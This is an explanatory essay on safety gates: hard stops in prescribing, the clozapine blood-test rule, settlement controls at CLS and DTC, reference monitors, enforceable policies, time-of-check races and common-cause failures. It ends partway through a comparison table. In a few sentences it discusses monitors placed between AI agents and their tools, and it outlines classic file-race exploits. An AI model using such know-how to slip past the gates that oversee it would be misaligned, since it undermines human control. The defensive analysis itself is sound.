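Prescribing software usually gives a *soft stop*, a warning that the doctor can dismiss with a click. Doctors dismiss between 49 and 96 per cent of drug-safety alerts, according to figures cited in *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of 69 studies. Even so, almost all of those studies found that alerts improved prescribing. A *hard stop* makes casual overrides difficult by blocking the order until the doctor does something more demanding, such as phoning a pharmacist.

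Researchers in Philadelphia tested a nearly hard stop in a randomised trial, summarised in *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011). Warfarin prevents blood clots, and patients who take it with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole are much more likely to bleed. Pharmacists already phoned clinicians who ordered the two together, but some clinicians still went ahead. In August 2006, the researchers assigned nearly 2,000 junior doctors and nurse practitioners either to continue with the phone calls or to get a pop-up that blocked the second drug. Clinicians could get past the pop-up by calling the pharmacy or by stating that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular type of pneumonia. They gave that reason only seven times.

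The trial counted an alert as successful if the clinician did not reorder the blocked drug within ten minutes. In the pop-up group, 57 per cent of the 194 alerts succeeded. In the other group, the computer recorded 148 occasions when the alert would have appeared but did not show it, and clinicians went without ordering the drug in 13.5 per cent of those cases. The effect was greatest in the first three months and then declined, though the groups still differed at the end.

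The alert also kept drugs from people who needed them. One patient got the antibiotic three days late, and a critically ill patient did not get it to prevent infection. Two others went without warfarin, one for a day and the other for three days. Their records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused, but the hospital's ethics board considered the delays serious enough to end the trial early. The board had at first questioned whether the trial was ethical, because it was sure the alert would work and did not want to deny it to half the clinicians.

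Four patients is a small number among 8,826 prescriptions, but the alert appeared for only 52 patients in the pop-up group. If all four were among those 52, about one in 13 had a treatment delayed or missed. Nobody counted the bleeds that the alert prevented, and Strom and Schinnar accept that the trial can't show whether the benefits outweighed the harm. The trial does show that judging a stop by how often people obey it can be misleading, because some of the clinicians who obeyed this alert should not have.

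The trade-off can be written down. Suppose that a fraction *w* of the orders a stop blocks really are wrong, that each of these would have caused harm *H*, and that blocking a correct order causes harm *D* through delay. The stop does more good than harm, compared with letting every order through, if

*w* × *H* > (1 − *w*) × *D*.

If a delay is a tenth as harmful as a wrong drug, the stop is worthwhile when more than one blocked order in 11 is wrong. If the two are equally harmful, more than half of the blocked orders must be wrong. A feeding-tube connector easily meets either threshold, because nobody ever needs to put liquid food into a vein, so practically every connection it blocks is wrong. Brian Strom, who led the trial, says in HCPLive's *Do CPOE alerts do more harm than good* that he would reserve hard stops for situations with no acceptable alternative, such as when a doctor prescribes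 the acne drug isotretinoin, which can cause birth defects, to a pregnant woman.

The warfarin alert was a much closer case. The combination is usually a bad idea, but some patients urgently need both drugs, and the computer could not identify them. A faster way to reach a pharmacist would have reduced *D*, and information about why the doctor wanted the antibiotic would have raised *w*. A hospital also has to compare a hard stop with a soft one, since a warning may prevent some of the same errors without blocking anyone. Three of four studies that compared the two directly favoured the hard stop.

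### No blood test, no clozapine

Clozapine often helps people with schizophrenia when other drugs have failed. In probably fewer than one in 100 patients, it also causes a severe loss of the white blood cells that fight infection. Several patients in Finland died of this in 1975, and the manufacturer withdrew the drug in many countries. The FDA approved it in 1989 on condition that patients had regular blood tests, a rule that became known as "no blood, no drug".

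In its later form, the rule stopped pharmacists from dispensing the drug without authorisation from a national register, in which doctors, pharmacies and patients all had to enrol. Patients had a blood test every week for six months, every two weeks for the next six, and every month after that for as long as they took the drug. A doctor could override a low blood count by recording that the benefits of continuing outweighed the risk.

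A refusal delayed treatment for new patients, but it could also force someone already stable on clozapine to stop suddenly, which can bring back psychosis within days. In November 2021 the register moved to a new system, and many doctors and pharmacists could not enrol or get through to the helpline. Within a week, the FDA announced that it would not act against pharmacists who supplied the drug without authorisation, because it had decided that the faulty system was more dangerous to these patients than having no check.

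The FDA never fully enforced the programme again. In November 2024, its outside advisers voted 14 to 1 that the programme was no longer necessary for the safe use of clozapine. In February 2025 the FDA told doctors and pharmacies that it no longer expected them to take part, and it formally ended the programme that June. It had concluded that the risk still existed, but that clozapine's benefits would outweigh its risks without the programme, and that ending the programme would make the drug easier to get. Many psychiatrists had long complained that the paperwork discouraged them from prescribing clozapine to people who had run out of other options. The register did not include patients who never started the drug because of the paperwork, so it could not be used to measure the full harm the rule caused.

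The FDA still recommends the same blood tests, and the drug still carries the agency's most serious type of warning, but the tests are now a policy rather than a gate. Monthly tests for life were always the hardest part to justify, because most cases occur in the first few months. A gate limited to that period might have kept much of the protection with far less burden. Decades of compulsory testing may also have taught doctors to test without being forced to, which would have made the programme less necessary. Doctors who start prescribing clozapine now may not learn that habit, and pharmacists no longer have to refuse the tablets if a doctor forgets the test.

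## How does a settlement system refuse a transaction?

A trade in a financial market begins as an agreement. Each side still has to hand over money or securities, often a day or two later, and one side may deliver its part and get nothing back. On 26 June 1974, this happened to banks that had traded currencies with Bankhaus Herstatt, a medium-sized German bank.

The German bank Herstatt had lost heavily on currency speculation, and its supervisor closed it in the middle of the business day (European Central Bank, *More than thirty years after the “Herstatt” case, foreign exchange settlement risk*, 2007). Some of its trading partners had already paid it Deutsche marks in Germany and expected dollars in New York, where the markets had only just opened. The New York bank that held Herstatt's dollar account then stopped all payments from it. *Settlement risk in foreign exchange markets and CLS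 Bank* (Galati, 2002) puts the transactions Herstatt still had to settle at an estimated $200 million. The banks that had paid could only claim their money as unsecured creditors in the insolvency.

Banks that had never dealt with Herstatt were affected too. Many in New York refused to pay anyone until they could confirm that their own money had arrived. Over the next three days, the funds moving through the city's interbank netting system fell by an estimated 60 per cent. The turmoil subsided only after the major central banks signalled that they would supply enough cash, according to *Uncovering FX settlement risk* (2026), an article from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks.

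The banks that lost money had made ordinary payments. The marks moved during German business hours and the dollars during American ones, and neither transfer depended on the other. A 1995 survey by central banks found that more than three days could pass between when a bank could no longer cancel its payment and when it knew for certain that it had received the other currency. The sum at risk with a single trading partner could exceed the bank's capital.

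### Making each payment a condition of the other

*Clearing* is the work that follows a trade, such as confirming its terms and calculating what each firm owes. It often includes *netting*, which offsets debts that run in opposite directions so that firms transfer only the difference. *Settlement* is the transfer of the money and securities. A transfer has *finality* once nobody can reverse it, even if the firm that made it then fails. Finality makes settlement a consequential action, so a check is of little use unless it happens before settlement.

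Settlement systems have two standard ways to avoid another Herstatt. Under *delivery versus payment*, securities change hands only if payment is made. *Payment versus payment* applies the same idea to currencies, so neither side's payment becomes final unless the other's does.

A group of large banks set up CLS Bank to settle currency trades by payment versus payment. It opened in September 2002 with seven currencies and now handles 18, according to CLS. Each member has one account, divided by currency. CLS runs risk tests on each trade and changes both members' accounts at the same moment if the trade passes, or moves neither currency if it fails.

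The central rule, as Galati describes it, is that a member's overall balance across all currencies in CLS may never fall below zero. Suppose a bank with an empty account is due to receive $60 million in exchange for yen worth $60 million. The yen might rise before the bank pays them in, so CLS counts the yen debt at a little over its market value. If it adds 5 per cent (an invented figure), the debt counts as $63 million and the bank's balance would be minus $3 million. CLS holds the trade until the bank pays in at least $3 million. CLS also limits how far a member can be overdrawn in any one currency.

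If a bank fails before its side of a trade is ready, the other bank keeps its principal. But if CLS only returned the money, a bank that was counting on yen that afternoon might be in difficulty with dollars instead. BIS's *How CLS works* explains that CLS therefore has standby credit lines with major banks, which it uses to swap the returned currency for the one the surviving bank was expecting. Banks can submit trades worth more than those lines cover, so a surviving bank may still receive the wrong currency. There is also a small chance that a member fails to pay in on a day when exchange rates move by more than CLS has allowed for. CLS could then be short of money, and the surviving members would have to share the loss.

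Payment versus payment protects only trades settled through it. In April 2025, banks settled more than $14 trillion of currency obligations on an average day, according to *Uncovering FX settlement risk*. About 36 per cent went through payment-versus-payment systems. Another 54 per cent was settled by methods such as netting, which reduce the risk without removing it. The remaining 10 per cent, more than $1.4 trillion a day, had no protection, and the banks involved could have lost the full amount, as Herstatt's trading partners did.

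A quarter of those unprotected payments, $347 billion a day, could have used a payment-versus-payment system. According to anecdotal accounts, some trades missed the cut-off time and some banks found the payment schedule hard to meet. Nurses gave similar explanations about bar-code scanners. For the other three-quarters, the trading partner had no access to a suitable system, or the system did not accept the currency or the type of trade, such as same-day trades, which come too late for the deadlines.

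The unprotected share has more than halved since a 2006 survey, from 32 to 15 per cent when measured on the same basis. But the share settled through payment-versus-payment systems rose only from 54 to 56 per cent. Most of the improvement came from netting, which leaves less money at risk but doesn't make either payment depend on the other.

### Two tests at the Depository Trust Company

The Depository Trust Company (DTC) in New York is the world's largest securities depository. It holds shares and bonds for banks and brokers, which it calls *participants*, and transfers them between accounts by computer. The industry created it in 1973, when firms were delivering so many paper certificates that theft, fraud and loss had become serious risks.

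In a rule filing, DTC (2025) defines delivery versus payment as the delivery of securities to the buyer's account together with a debit for their price. Payment comes at the end of the day, when DTC adds up each participant's debits and credits and the participant pays or receives the net amount. Until then, DTC treats the new securities as collateral, and a buyer that fails to pay does not get to keep them.

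This arrangement saves a great deal of cash, but participants owe money for hours at a time. DTC therefore applies two tests, set out in its *Settlement Service Guide* (2026), before completing a purchase.

The *net debit cap* limits how much a participant may owe at any point in the day, after subtracting what it is due to receive. DTC recalculates the cap daily by averaging the participant's three highest debts from the past 70 business days and multiplying the result by a factor between one and two. No cap can exceed a general maximum, which DTC sets below the total cash it could raise.

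The *collateral monitor* tracks whether DTC could recover the debt by selling what is in the participant's account. DTC values securities at the previous day's closing price and subtracts a *haircut*, a percentage that allows for a fall in price before it could sell them. Haircuts range from 2 to 100 per cent. The rule is

value of collateral after haircuts − net debt ≥ 0.

The two tests can give different answers. Suppose two participants each have a cap of $100 million and each want to buy $30 million of shares with a 10 per cent haircut. The shares count as collateral, but only for $27 million.

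| | Participant A | Participant B |
|---|---|---|
| Net debt before the purchase | 80 | 60 |
| Net debt after it | 110 | 90 |
| Cap | 100 | 100 |
| **Result of the cap test** | **Fails by 10** | **Passes** |
| Collateral before the purchase, after haircuts | 95 | 62 |
| Collateral after it | 122 | 89 |
| **Result of the collateral test** | **Passes** | **Fails by 1** |

A has plenty of collateral, but DTC might not be able to raise $110 million in cash for A by the end of the day. DTC could cover B's debt of $90 million, but if B failed, selling its collateral would bring in only $89 million at DTC's valuation. Both purchases therefore wait. With a 5 per cent haircut instead, DTC would value B's shares at $28.5 million and B's purchase would go through.

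DTC also applies the collateral test to the firm delivering the securities. A sale usually improves that firm's position, because the firm gives up shares that count for $27 million as collateral and gets a credit of $30 million. Giving securities away, or selling them for less than their collateral value, weakens its position, and DTC holds the delivery if the firm's collateral would no longer cover its debt.

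A participant can't use shares in itself or its affiliates as collateral, according to DTC's *Disclosure Framework for Covered Clearing Agencies and Financial Market Infrastructures* (2026). If the participant failed, those shares would lose their value just when DTC needed them. The rule guards against a common-cause failure, much as reactor designers do by giving each channel its own power supply.

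Some activities override both tests, including DTC's monthly bills, corrections to earlier entries, certain dividend and interest charges, and purchases of mutual funds through a particular service. Several of these are charges that DTC itself imposes, and it would make little sense to let a participant avoid a bill by reaching its cap. Still, these activities can raise a participant's debt above its cap.

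### Waiting instead of refusing

DTC seldom rejects a transaction outright. It puts the transaction in a queue and tries again when something changes, and only drops it if it is still incomplete when processing ends for the day. The participant then has to enter it again on a later day. (A participant can ask DTC to drop a transaction at once if it can't go through immediately.)

Participant A needs a credit of at least $10 million. It could sell securities, receive a dividend or interest payment, or wire cash to DTC, which normally has to arrive by 3:10 p.m. Participant B needs only $1 million more in collateral. It could wire that amount or offer other securities that it holds at DTC but has not yet designated as collateral. The software completes the purchase once the shortfall is covered, without anyone having to approve it.

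A false refusal does much less harm in a settlement system than in a hospital, because the refused transaction waits in a queue and can still go through later. Completing a share purchase at two o'clock instead of eleven usually does little harm, but the patients in Philadelphia whose antibiotic or warfarin came days late under the hard stop could have been harmed by the delay. DTC can therefore set strict limits even though they often delay sound transactions.

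Queued transactions can also block each other, which is called *gridlock*. Suppose that firms C and D each owe $95 million against a cap of $100 million. C has bought bonds from D for $30 million, and D has bought shares from C for $28 million. Processed separately, the purchases would raise C's debt to $125 million and D's to $123 million, so both would wait, each for money the other would have supplied. According to DTCC, DTC's parent company, DTC deals with gridlock by calculating the effect of such transactions together. C would then owe $97 million and D $93 million, and both purchases would go through if both firms also had enough collateral.

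Payment versus payment may help prevent the kind of gridlock that followed Herstatt's closure, when banks in New York held back payments because they feared getting nothing in return. A bank has less reason to wait if it knows its payment can't go through without the matching payment.

### Who bears the loss when a participant fails?

If a participant can't pay at the end of the day, DTC's first aim is to complete settlement for everyone else. According to DTC, the money comes from these sources:

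1. DTC takes the failed participant's own deposit in the *Participants Fund*, a pool of cash to which every participant contributes.
2. If that is too little, it uses the rest of the fund, to which participants must contribute $1.15 billion in total, and can borrow from a group of banks against the failed participant's collateral. It also has cash from selling its own notes to investors.
3. Over the following days, it sells the collateral, repays the banks and refills the fund.
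4. If prices have fallen so far that the sale does not cover the debt, the participants share the loss in proportion. They can limit their share, but not escape it, by leaving DTC.

The minimum deposit in the fund is $7,500, but participants that run up larger debts during the day have to contribute more. DTC also tests the bank loan by drawing on it at least twice a year. Without these tests, a fault in the loan arrangements could stay hidden until a default, just as a fault in an aircraft's unchecked standby channel could stay hidden until the channel is needed.

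DTC says that collateral fully covers every debt in its system and that no participant can owe more than DTC can raise. This is true only by DTC's own valuation, which applies haircuts to the previous day's prices. DTC acknowledges that the haircuts may not be enough if prices fall dramatically during the day, although it can revalue securities before the day ends.

DTC has also sized its cash to cover only one failure, that of the largest participant and its affiliates, in "extreme but plausible" conditions. The caps keep each participant's debt below the total that DTC could raise, but the combined debt of several participants could exceed that total. A market crash could cause more than one participant to fail and reduce the value of everyone's collateral at the same time.

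DTC has the hard settlement constraints that Ciappa attributes to clearing systems. Its software holds a transaction that fails the tests, even if both firms want it to go through. But the purchases that pass are still made on credit, so much of the protection comes from containing defaults. DTC can keep most defaults from spreading by paying with money it has collected or arranged beforehand, and in a bad enough case the surviving participants pay.

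### Central counterparties and margin

Unlike DTC, a *central counterparty* guarantees trades by acting as the buyer to each seller and the seller to each buyer. If firm E sells shares to firm F, the central counterparty buys from E and sells to F, so neither firm has to worry that the other will fail before settlement. DTCC also owns two central counterparties, one mainly for shares and corporate bonds and the other for US government securities.

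CLS protects the principal of a trade, but a bank whose trading partner fails may still have to replace the trade at a worse price. A central counterparty takes on that risk and asks members for *margin*, which is money or securities to cover what their trades might lose. Suppose F has agreed to buy shares from E for $10 million and fails before paying. If the price has dropped by 6 per cent, the central counterparty has to pay E the full $10 million but can resell the shares for only $9.4 million. Margin of $600,000 from F would cover the difference. If the price had dropped by 10 per cent, the other $400,000 would have to come from elsewhere.

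International principles require a central counterparty to collect enough margin and other money in advance to cover its exposure to each member "with a high degree of confidence". It must also hold enough additional money to survive the default of its largest member and that member's affiliates in extreme but plausible markets. If it handles particularly complex risks or is important to several countries' financial systems, it must be able to survive the default of the two largest. American rules do not let it count money it could demand from members only after a default, presumably because the members might be short of cash themselves by then.

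A central counterparty can block a trade by declining to take it on, for instance because a member has not supplied enough margin. Margin doesn't stop anyone from failing, and the counterparty's guarantee takes effect only after a failure.

The United States is extending central clearing to most of the market in Treasury securities, the federal government's bonds and bills. In December 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, adopted a rule for the clearing agencies that handle these securities. According to the SEC, each agency must have written policies requiring its direct members to submit all their eligible trades for clearing, and must monitor whether they do. The SEC later postponed the deadlines by a year, to 31 December 2026 for purchases and sales and 30 June 2027 for *repo* trades, which are in effect short-term loans secured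 on Treasury securities. The SEC has also approved two new clearing agencies for this market, run by the exchange groups CME and ICE, according to the U.S. Treasury.

The rule requires the use of a safeguard, much as federal standards require oven makers to fit an interlock. Once a trade enters the clearing agency, the agency's limits and margin requirements apply. Whether members submit their trades depends on policies, monitoring and how the agency responds to those that don't.

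### A mistaken trade can settle perfectly

A trader who means to buy $3 million of shares might type $30 million. If the firm has room under its cap and enough collateral, the purchase passes both of DTC's tests, because they measure whether the firm can pay, not whether anyone wanted the trade. Tests like these would also pass a payment that an AI agent requested by mistake from a well-funded account.

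The check for such an error has to come before the order reaches the exchange. At that stage the broker's software can compare the order's size and price with preset limits, and a refusal delays the trader by a few seconds. Once the exchange has matched the order, the seller has a contract and may already have spent the proceeds. Brokers setting these limits face the same choice as hospitals between soft and hard stops. A firm that wants to catch both mistyped orders and unaffordable ones needs limits at both points, because neither check reliably catches both kinds.

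DTC's *Receiver Authorized Delivery* service lets a firm check what others send it. The firm sets limits, either for all trading partners or for a particular one. Deliveries below the limit go through automatically, and larger ones wait until the firm approves or rejects them. This can catch a delivery for the wrong amount, because staff there can compare it with what the firm agreed to buy.

A firm can also switch its limits off. DTC then processes nearly all incoming transactions, though a few types always need approval. DTC suggests a firm might do this when it has no time to adjust its limits for individual trading partners. The convenience is understandable, but a firm is likely to be that short of time on a busy day, when mistakes are also more likely. The override on Vanderbilt's drug cabinets had a similar purpose and the same weakness.

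### What the limits cost

The most obvious cost is cash, because a participant that reaches its cap has to find money during the day, possibly before its own customers have paid. CLS members have to pay on a strict timetable, sometimes outside normal business hours. Netting greatly reduces the amount they need. CLS reports that members that use both netting and an additional tool for managing cash have to fund, on average, less than 1 per cent of the value of their trades. A requirement that small is easy to meet in a calm market, but a bank that can't meet it under stress will delay other members' trades as well as its own.

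DTC's caps can also restrict the wrong firms, because they are based on how much a participant has owed before rather than how much more it could safely owe. A sound firm that suddenly has to trade far more than usual may hit its cap, while a weakening firm with a history of large debts still has plenty of room. DTC tries to correct for this by rating participants' finances, keeping the weaker ones on a watch list and reducing their caps where necessary. A model produces the ratings, but analysts can override them if, say, a firm has changed its senior managers or has trouble with its regulator, so the limits that the software enforces depend partly on human judgment.

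Centralising settlement also concentrates risk. Before CLS, a technical fault at one bank delayed that bank's payments, but a long fault at CLS could hold up trades in 18 currencies. DTC accepts that institutions like itself "have the potential to concentrate risk", and the United States has designated it as systemically important. DTC and its two sister companies have the same owner and share some risk procedures, so a serious mistake in a shared procedure could affect all three.

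In a crisis, the people who run DTC can also use their discretion to demand larger deposits, raise haircuts in the middle of the day, and lower the cap of any or all participants to as little as one dollar. A participant with a one-dollar cap must pay in advance for almost every purchase. DTC regards lowering caps this far as its likely response if several participants failed together and used up its cash.

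The measure would protect DTC almost completely, because nobody could owe it a significant amount. But every participant would have to raise cash on the day when it was hardest to find, a problem DTC recognises when it warns of "non-routine liquidity demands". A firm that could have paid by the evening might not be able to pay by noon, and the firms waiting for its money would then have to raise cash elsewhere. In normal times, DTC gives ten business days' notice before it lowers the general maximum.

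## What can a gate check, and what does it need in order to hold?

A reactor trip, a weapon's code and DTC's debt cap use different equipment but can fail in similar ways. Someone may bypass the check, tamper with it, or rely on it to catch something it can't measure. Computer scientists have studied these problems in general terms since the early 1970s, when the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer.

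### The reference monitor

Until then, the Air Force had mostly kept outsiders away from its computers and cleared every user to the highest level. That defence could not work if people without clearance were to log in legitimately and run their own programs. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, set out an expert panel's answer, the *reference monitor*. Whenever a program tries to use data, a device or another program, the monitor compares the attempt with a list of what that user may do. The mechanism has to meet three requirements:

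1. Every action passes through it.
2. The actor cannot alter it.
3. It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

The requirements depend on one another. Anderson reasoned that if some programs may skip the check, they become part of the security mechanism, so they must also be tamper-proof and small. He described a commercial computer, the HIS 635, that met none of the three requirements. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but to read or write files, a program called on the operating system, most of which ran with that restriction switched off. The operating system could not serve as the monitor itself, because it had at least 200,000 instructions, far too many to verify, and testers had broken into it several times, which showed that it was not tamper-proof.

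Anderson did not accept break-in tests as proof of security. Every team of testers he knew of had broken in, and he argued that if one had failed, the system's security would still have been unknown. Ordinary use reveals even less, because people soon complain when a gate refuses a proper request, but nobody notices an unintended way through until someone uses it. Designers therefore want a gate small enough to inspect line by line.

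A gate can be much simpler than the system it guards. Bloomfield and Rushby compare a reactor's protection system to a check on an animal's temperature, breathing and heart rate, which gives a fair idea of its health without a model of its organs. They recommend such guards where a good result is hard to produce but easier to check. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes placing Anderson's monitor between an AI agent and its tools.

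The concept leaves a lot out. Anderson assumed that the system already knew who each user was, that the hardware worked and that guards protected the building. He also warned that a dishonest programmer writing the monitor could hide a way past it. A nurse who scans a copied wristband gives false information to an intact scanner, and none of the three requirements prevents that.

### Refusing by default and granting little

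In 1975 Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published eight design principles for protecting information in computers, which Levchenko (2017) reproduces in *Principles*, a set of lecture slides. One is *fail-safe defaults*, which means that the system refuses everything it has not explicitly permitted. This makes omissions easier to notice. If a company pays only the suppliers on an approved list and a clerk leaves one out, the unpaid supplier soon complains. If the company instead blocks only known fraudsters, one who is missing from the list gets paid and has no reason to report the mistake.

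Mistakenly refusing an action can be unsafe, as it was for patients who suddenly could not get clozapine and for the pilots at Warsaw whose thrust reversers stayed locked. Saltzer and Schroeder call a mistaken refusal a safe situation, which is usually true for a computer file.

Under the principle of *least privilege*, each program and user gets only the access they need for their job. This limits the damage from a mistake and leaves fewer programs to investigate if someone misuses a privilege. It also makes gates easier to design. For example, if a shop's refund agent has no access to the payroll system, nobody has to write a rule about which salaries it may change.

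Saltzer and Schroeder also recommend locks that need two separate keys, so that no single accident, deception or breach of trust opens them. They mention nuclear weapons that fire only if two people each give the correct command. This protection fails if one person can get both keys.

### Rules that a monitor can enforce

A monitor has information about what has happened so far and what the actor is trying to do next, but not about what will happen later. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) shows that such a monitor can enforce a rule only if every violation can be identified at a specific step and nothing that happens afterward can put it right. Theorists call such a rule a *safety property*, using "safety" in a narrower sense than the everyday one.

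A run of the system is a sequence of steps *s*₁, *s*₂, *s*₃ and so on. A rule is a safety property if every run that breaks it contains a step *sᵢ* such that every possible run beginning with *s*₁ to *sᵢ* also breaks it. The monitor has to refuse the first such step.

"No transfer above £200" passes this test, because the violation is the transfer itself. "No more than £200 a day" also passes if the monitor keeps a running total. After transfers of £80 and £70, it refuses one of £60, which would bring the total to £210. Schneider's example is a rule that a program may not send messages after reading a certain file. The monitor needs to record only whether the program has read that file.

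The rule "every customer who pays eventually gets the service" fails Schneider's test because, however long a customer has waited, the service might still arrive. A monitor can block the seller from doing anything else until it serves the customer, but it can't make the seller provide the service. If the rule sets a deadline in minutes, it passes the test because a violation happens at a definite moment, but the monitor still can't enforce it because it can't stop time from passing. Passing the test is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a rule to be enforceable.

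Designers can sometimes get round this by changing the action. Ray (2026) points out in *What Can Be Enforced?* that a mechanism able to hold a payment until its confirmation arrives can enforce rules that a simple gate cannot. CLS does something similar when it settles both sides of a currency trade together.

The rule "act in the customer's interest" is much harder for a gate to check. Suppose an AI agent moves £5,000 of a customer's savings into shares. Whether this was in her interest depends on how the shares perform, when she needs the money and whether she would have done better to pay off a debt. The details of the transfer don't settle this, and reasonable people may still disagree about it years later.

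A bank can check stand-ins for the customer's interest, such as whether the transfer is below a limit, goes to an approved recipient and has the customer's confirmation. Schneider notes that enforcing a stricter rule also enforces any looser rule it implies, but blocks some acceptable actions. In the extreme case, a monitor refuses everything. But passing the bank's checks doesn't guarantee that a transfer is in the customer's interest, because a £150 transfer to an approved recipient can meet all three conditions and still be a bad idea. The limit caps what the customer can lose, but someone still has to judge whether the transfer is wise.

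Some rules meet Schneider's condition and still need judgement. Ray's example is an assistant that must never email personal data to anyone who is not on an approved list. Any violation happens at a definite step, when the email goes out. But software first has to decide whether the text contains personal data, and it will sometimes miss personal data or flag text that has none. As with the voting rules for reactor channels, beyond a certain point the gate can't catch more violations without also blocking more legitimate emails, unless it has more information.

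A rule also has to cover every way of performing the act. Schneider warns that a system may offer many ways to send a message, some hidden deep inside it, and that the designer has to find them all. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) makes the same point about AI agents, where a gate can block only the operations visible from its position in the system.

### When the condition changes after the check

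Suppose an account holds £1,000 and two payments of £800 arrive almost together. The software checks the balance for the first payment and finds enough money. Before deducting that payment, it checks the balance for the second and again finds enough. Both payments pass the check and go out, leaving the account £600 overdrawn.

Programmers call this a *time-of-check to time-of-use* flaw. An engineer named McPhee described it in 1974, according to *Portably Solving File TOCTTOU Races with Hardness Amplification*, by Tsafrir, Hertz and colleagues. *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses*, by Bishop and Dilger, gives an example in which a user exploits the flaw deliberately. A program with full access to a computer checks that the user may write to a certain file, and then opens the file by name. Between the two steps, the user deletes the file and gives its name to the system's password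 file. The program then writes to the password file, which the user has no permission to change.

According to Bishop and Dilger, the flaw is exploitable only if time passes between the check and an action that relies on it, and an attacker can use that time to change what the program checked. Removing either condition prevents the attack. The program can keep the file open instead of looking up its name again, or store the file where the user cannot replace it. Similarly, payment software can reserve the money as part of the check, so that it checks the second payment against a balance of £200. It can also tie a manager's approval to an exact amount and recipient, so that changing either cancels the approval.

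Some conditions can't be frozen like this. For example, a patient's white blood cell count may fall the day after a normal test. Designers then have to check more often, or continuously, as a reactor's sensors do. AI agents face the same problem when a web page or file changes after the model has read it. The defences in *Mind the Gap* (2025) reduced the rate of such flaws in agents' runs only from 12 to 8 per cent, according to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026).

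### Many attempts and shared failures

A gate that stops 9,999 bad requests out of 10,000 sounds reliable. If it misses each one with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* gets through is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With *p* = 0.0001 and *n* = 1,000, this is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 9.5 per cent. Software can make 1,000 bad requests in an afternoon, which might take a person a whole career.

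An obvious remedy is to add a second gate. If both gates miss 1 bad request in 10,000 and their failures are independent, they miss the same one with probability 0.0001 × 0.0001, or 1 in 100 million. But suppose that a tenth of each gate's failures have a cause that defeats both, such as a wrong entry in a database that they both consult. Reliability engineers often call this fraction β. The chance that both fail is then about

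β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)² = 0.00001 + 0.0000000081,

or roughly 1 in 100,000. That is 1,000 times worse than with independent gates, and nearly all of it comes from the shared cause.

| Bad requests | One gate | Two independent gates | Two gates that share a tenth of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.000001% | 0.001% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.001% | 1% |
| 100,000 | Over 99.9% | 0.1% | 63% |

*Chance that at least one bad request gets through.*

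Adding a third gate that consults the same database would barely change the last column, whereas halving the shared fraction would almost halve the risk of a joint failure. Designers therefore try to build the gates differently, with separate data and teams. Bloomfield and Rushby have little doubt that this diversity helps, but they say it is very hard to show how much, and that nobody may simply assume the gates fail independently.

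The formula for repeated attempts also assumes that the attempts are independent, which is often untrue in software. A gate with fixed rules always returns the same result for the same request, so a miss rate of 1 in 10,000 may mean that one kind of bad request in 10,000 always gets through. Repeating a refused request then won't work, but an actor that varies its requests may find one that does and can keep using it. Limiting attempts helps whether or not they are independent. If a bank blocks a card after three different guesses at its four-digit PIN, a thief has only a 3 in 10,000 chance of guessing it.

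Attackers can also change *p*. In 2004 Dean and Hu proposed a defence against the file-swapping trick. The program would repeat its check many times, so an attacker would have to make the swap at exactly the right moment each time. If the attacker succeeds one time in ten, the chance of seven successes in a row is 1 in 10 million. The defence assumed that the attacker would sometimes fail. A year later, Tsafrir and colleagues report, another team defeated it by giving the program a file name that led through a long maze of folders, which slowed each check so much that the attacker could succeed almost every time. At 99.9 per cent per attempt, the same formula gives a chance of over 99 per cent for seven successes in a row.

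### Whether more safeguards make a system safer

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however carefully people run them. These systems have *interactive complexity*, so small failures combine in ways that designers did not foresee and operators can't follow as they happen. They also have *tight coupling*, so one event leads to the next before anyone can step in. Three Mile Island was his leading example. If he is right, an extra gate may do harm, because it is another part that can fail, confuse the operators or interact with other parts.

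Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations that seemed to contradict him, including air traffic control and aircraft carrier crews, which do dangerous, complicated work every day with few disasters. In their explanation, known as *high-reliability theory*, these organisations succeed because they have leaders who put safety first, constant training, spare equipment and staff, and authority for people close to a problem to act on it.

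The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. No weapon had ever produced an accidental nuclear explosion, which seemed to favour high-reliability theory. But Sagan found many more close calls than the public record had suggested, and concluded that Perrow's theory explained them better.

In one of the close calls, in January 1968, a B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near the American base at Thule in Greenland. The aircraft had been circling there as a backup to the base's early-warning radar, so that if the radar went silent, the crew could report whether the cause was an attack or a fault. If the aircraft had hit the radar, or one of its bombs had produced a nuclear explosion, commanders might have mistaken the accident for the start of a war.

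The dispute seems hard to settle with evidence, because Sagan can attribute a long record without disaster partly to luck, and his opponents can count each close call as a case where the safeguards worked. Designers can still draw some common advice from the theories. Bloomfield and Rushby urge them to ensure that backup mechanisms reduce tight coupling and complexity instead of adding to them. DTC's queue reduces tight coupling by letting a purchase that fails the tests wait while the firm finds the money.

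Leveson thinks both theories pay too much attention to how reliably the parts of a system work. In her view, accidents also happen when nobody adequately controls how the parts interact, even if each part meets its specification. These parts include people, managers and regulators as well as equipment. The lock on the Airbus at Warsaw met its specification. At Three Mile Island, the operators could not control the relief valve properly because their indicator misled them.

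Her argument also shows a limit of the arithmetic above, which assumes that a gate enforces the right rule and occasionally fails. A gate with the wrong rule lets through every bad request the rule doesn't cover, however reliable its parts are. Designers therefore also need to ask where a gate gets its information, who can change its limits and whether anyone would notice people bypassing it.

The table compares one gate from each field. It leaves out airliner departures because only people check them. None of the failures began with a broken part. This fits Leveson's view, but five selected examples can't prove it.

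| Gate | Condition checked | Checker | Override | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation: thrust-reverser lock on the A320 at Warsaw | Both main landing-gear legs are compressed | Sensors and computers | None for the crew | Stayed locked for nine seconds after touchdown |
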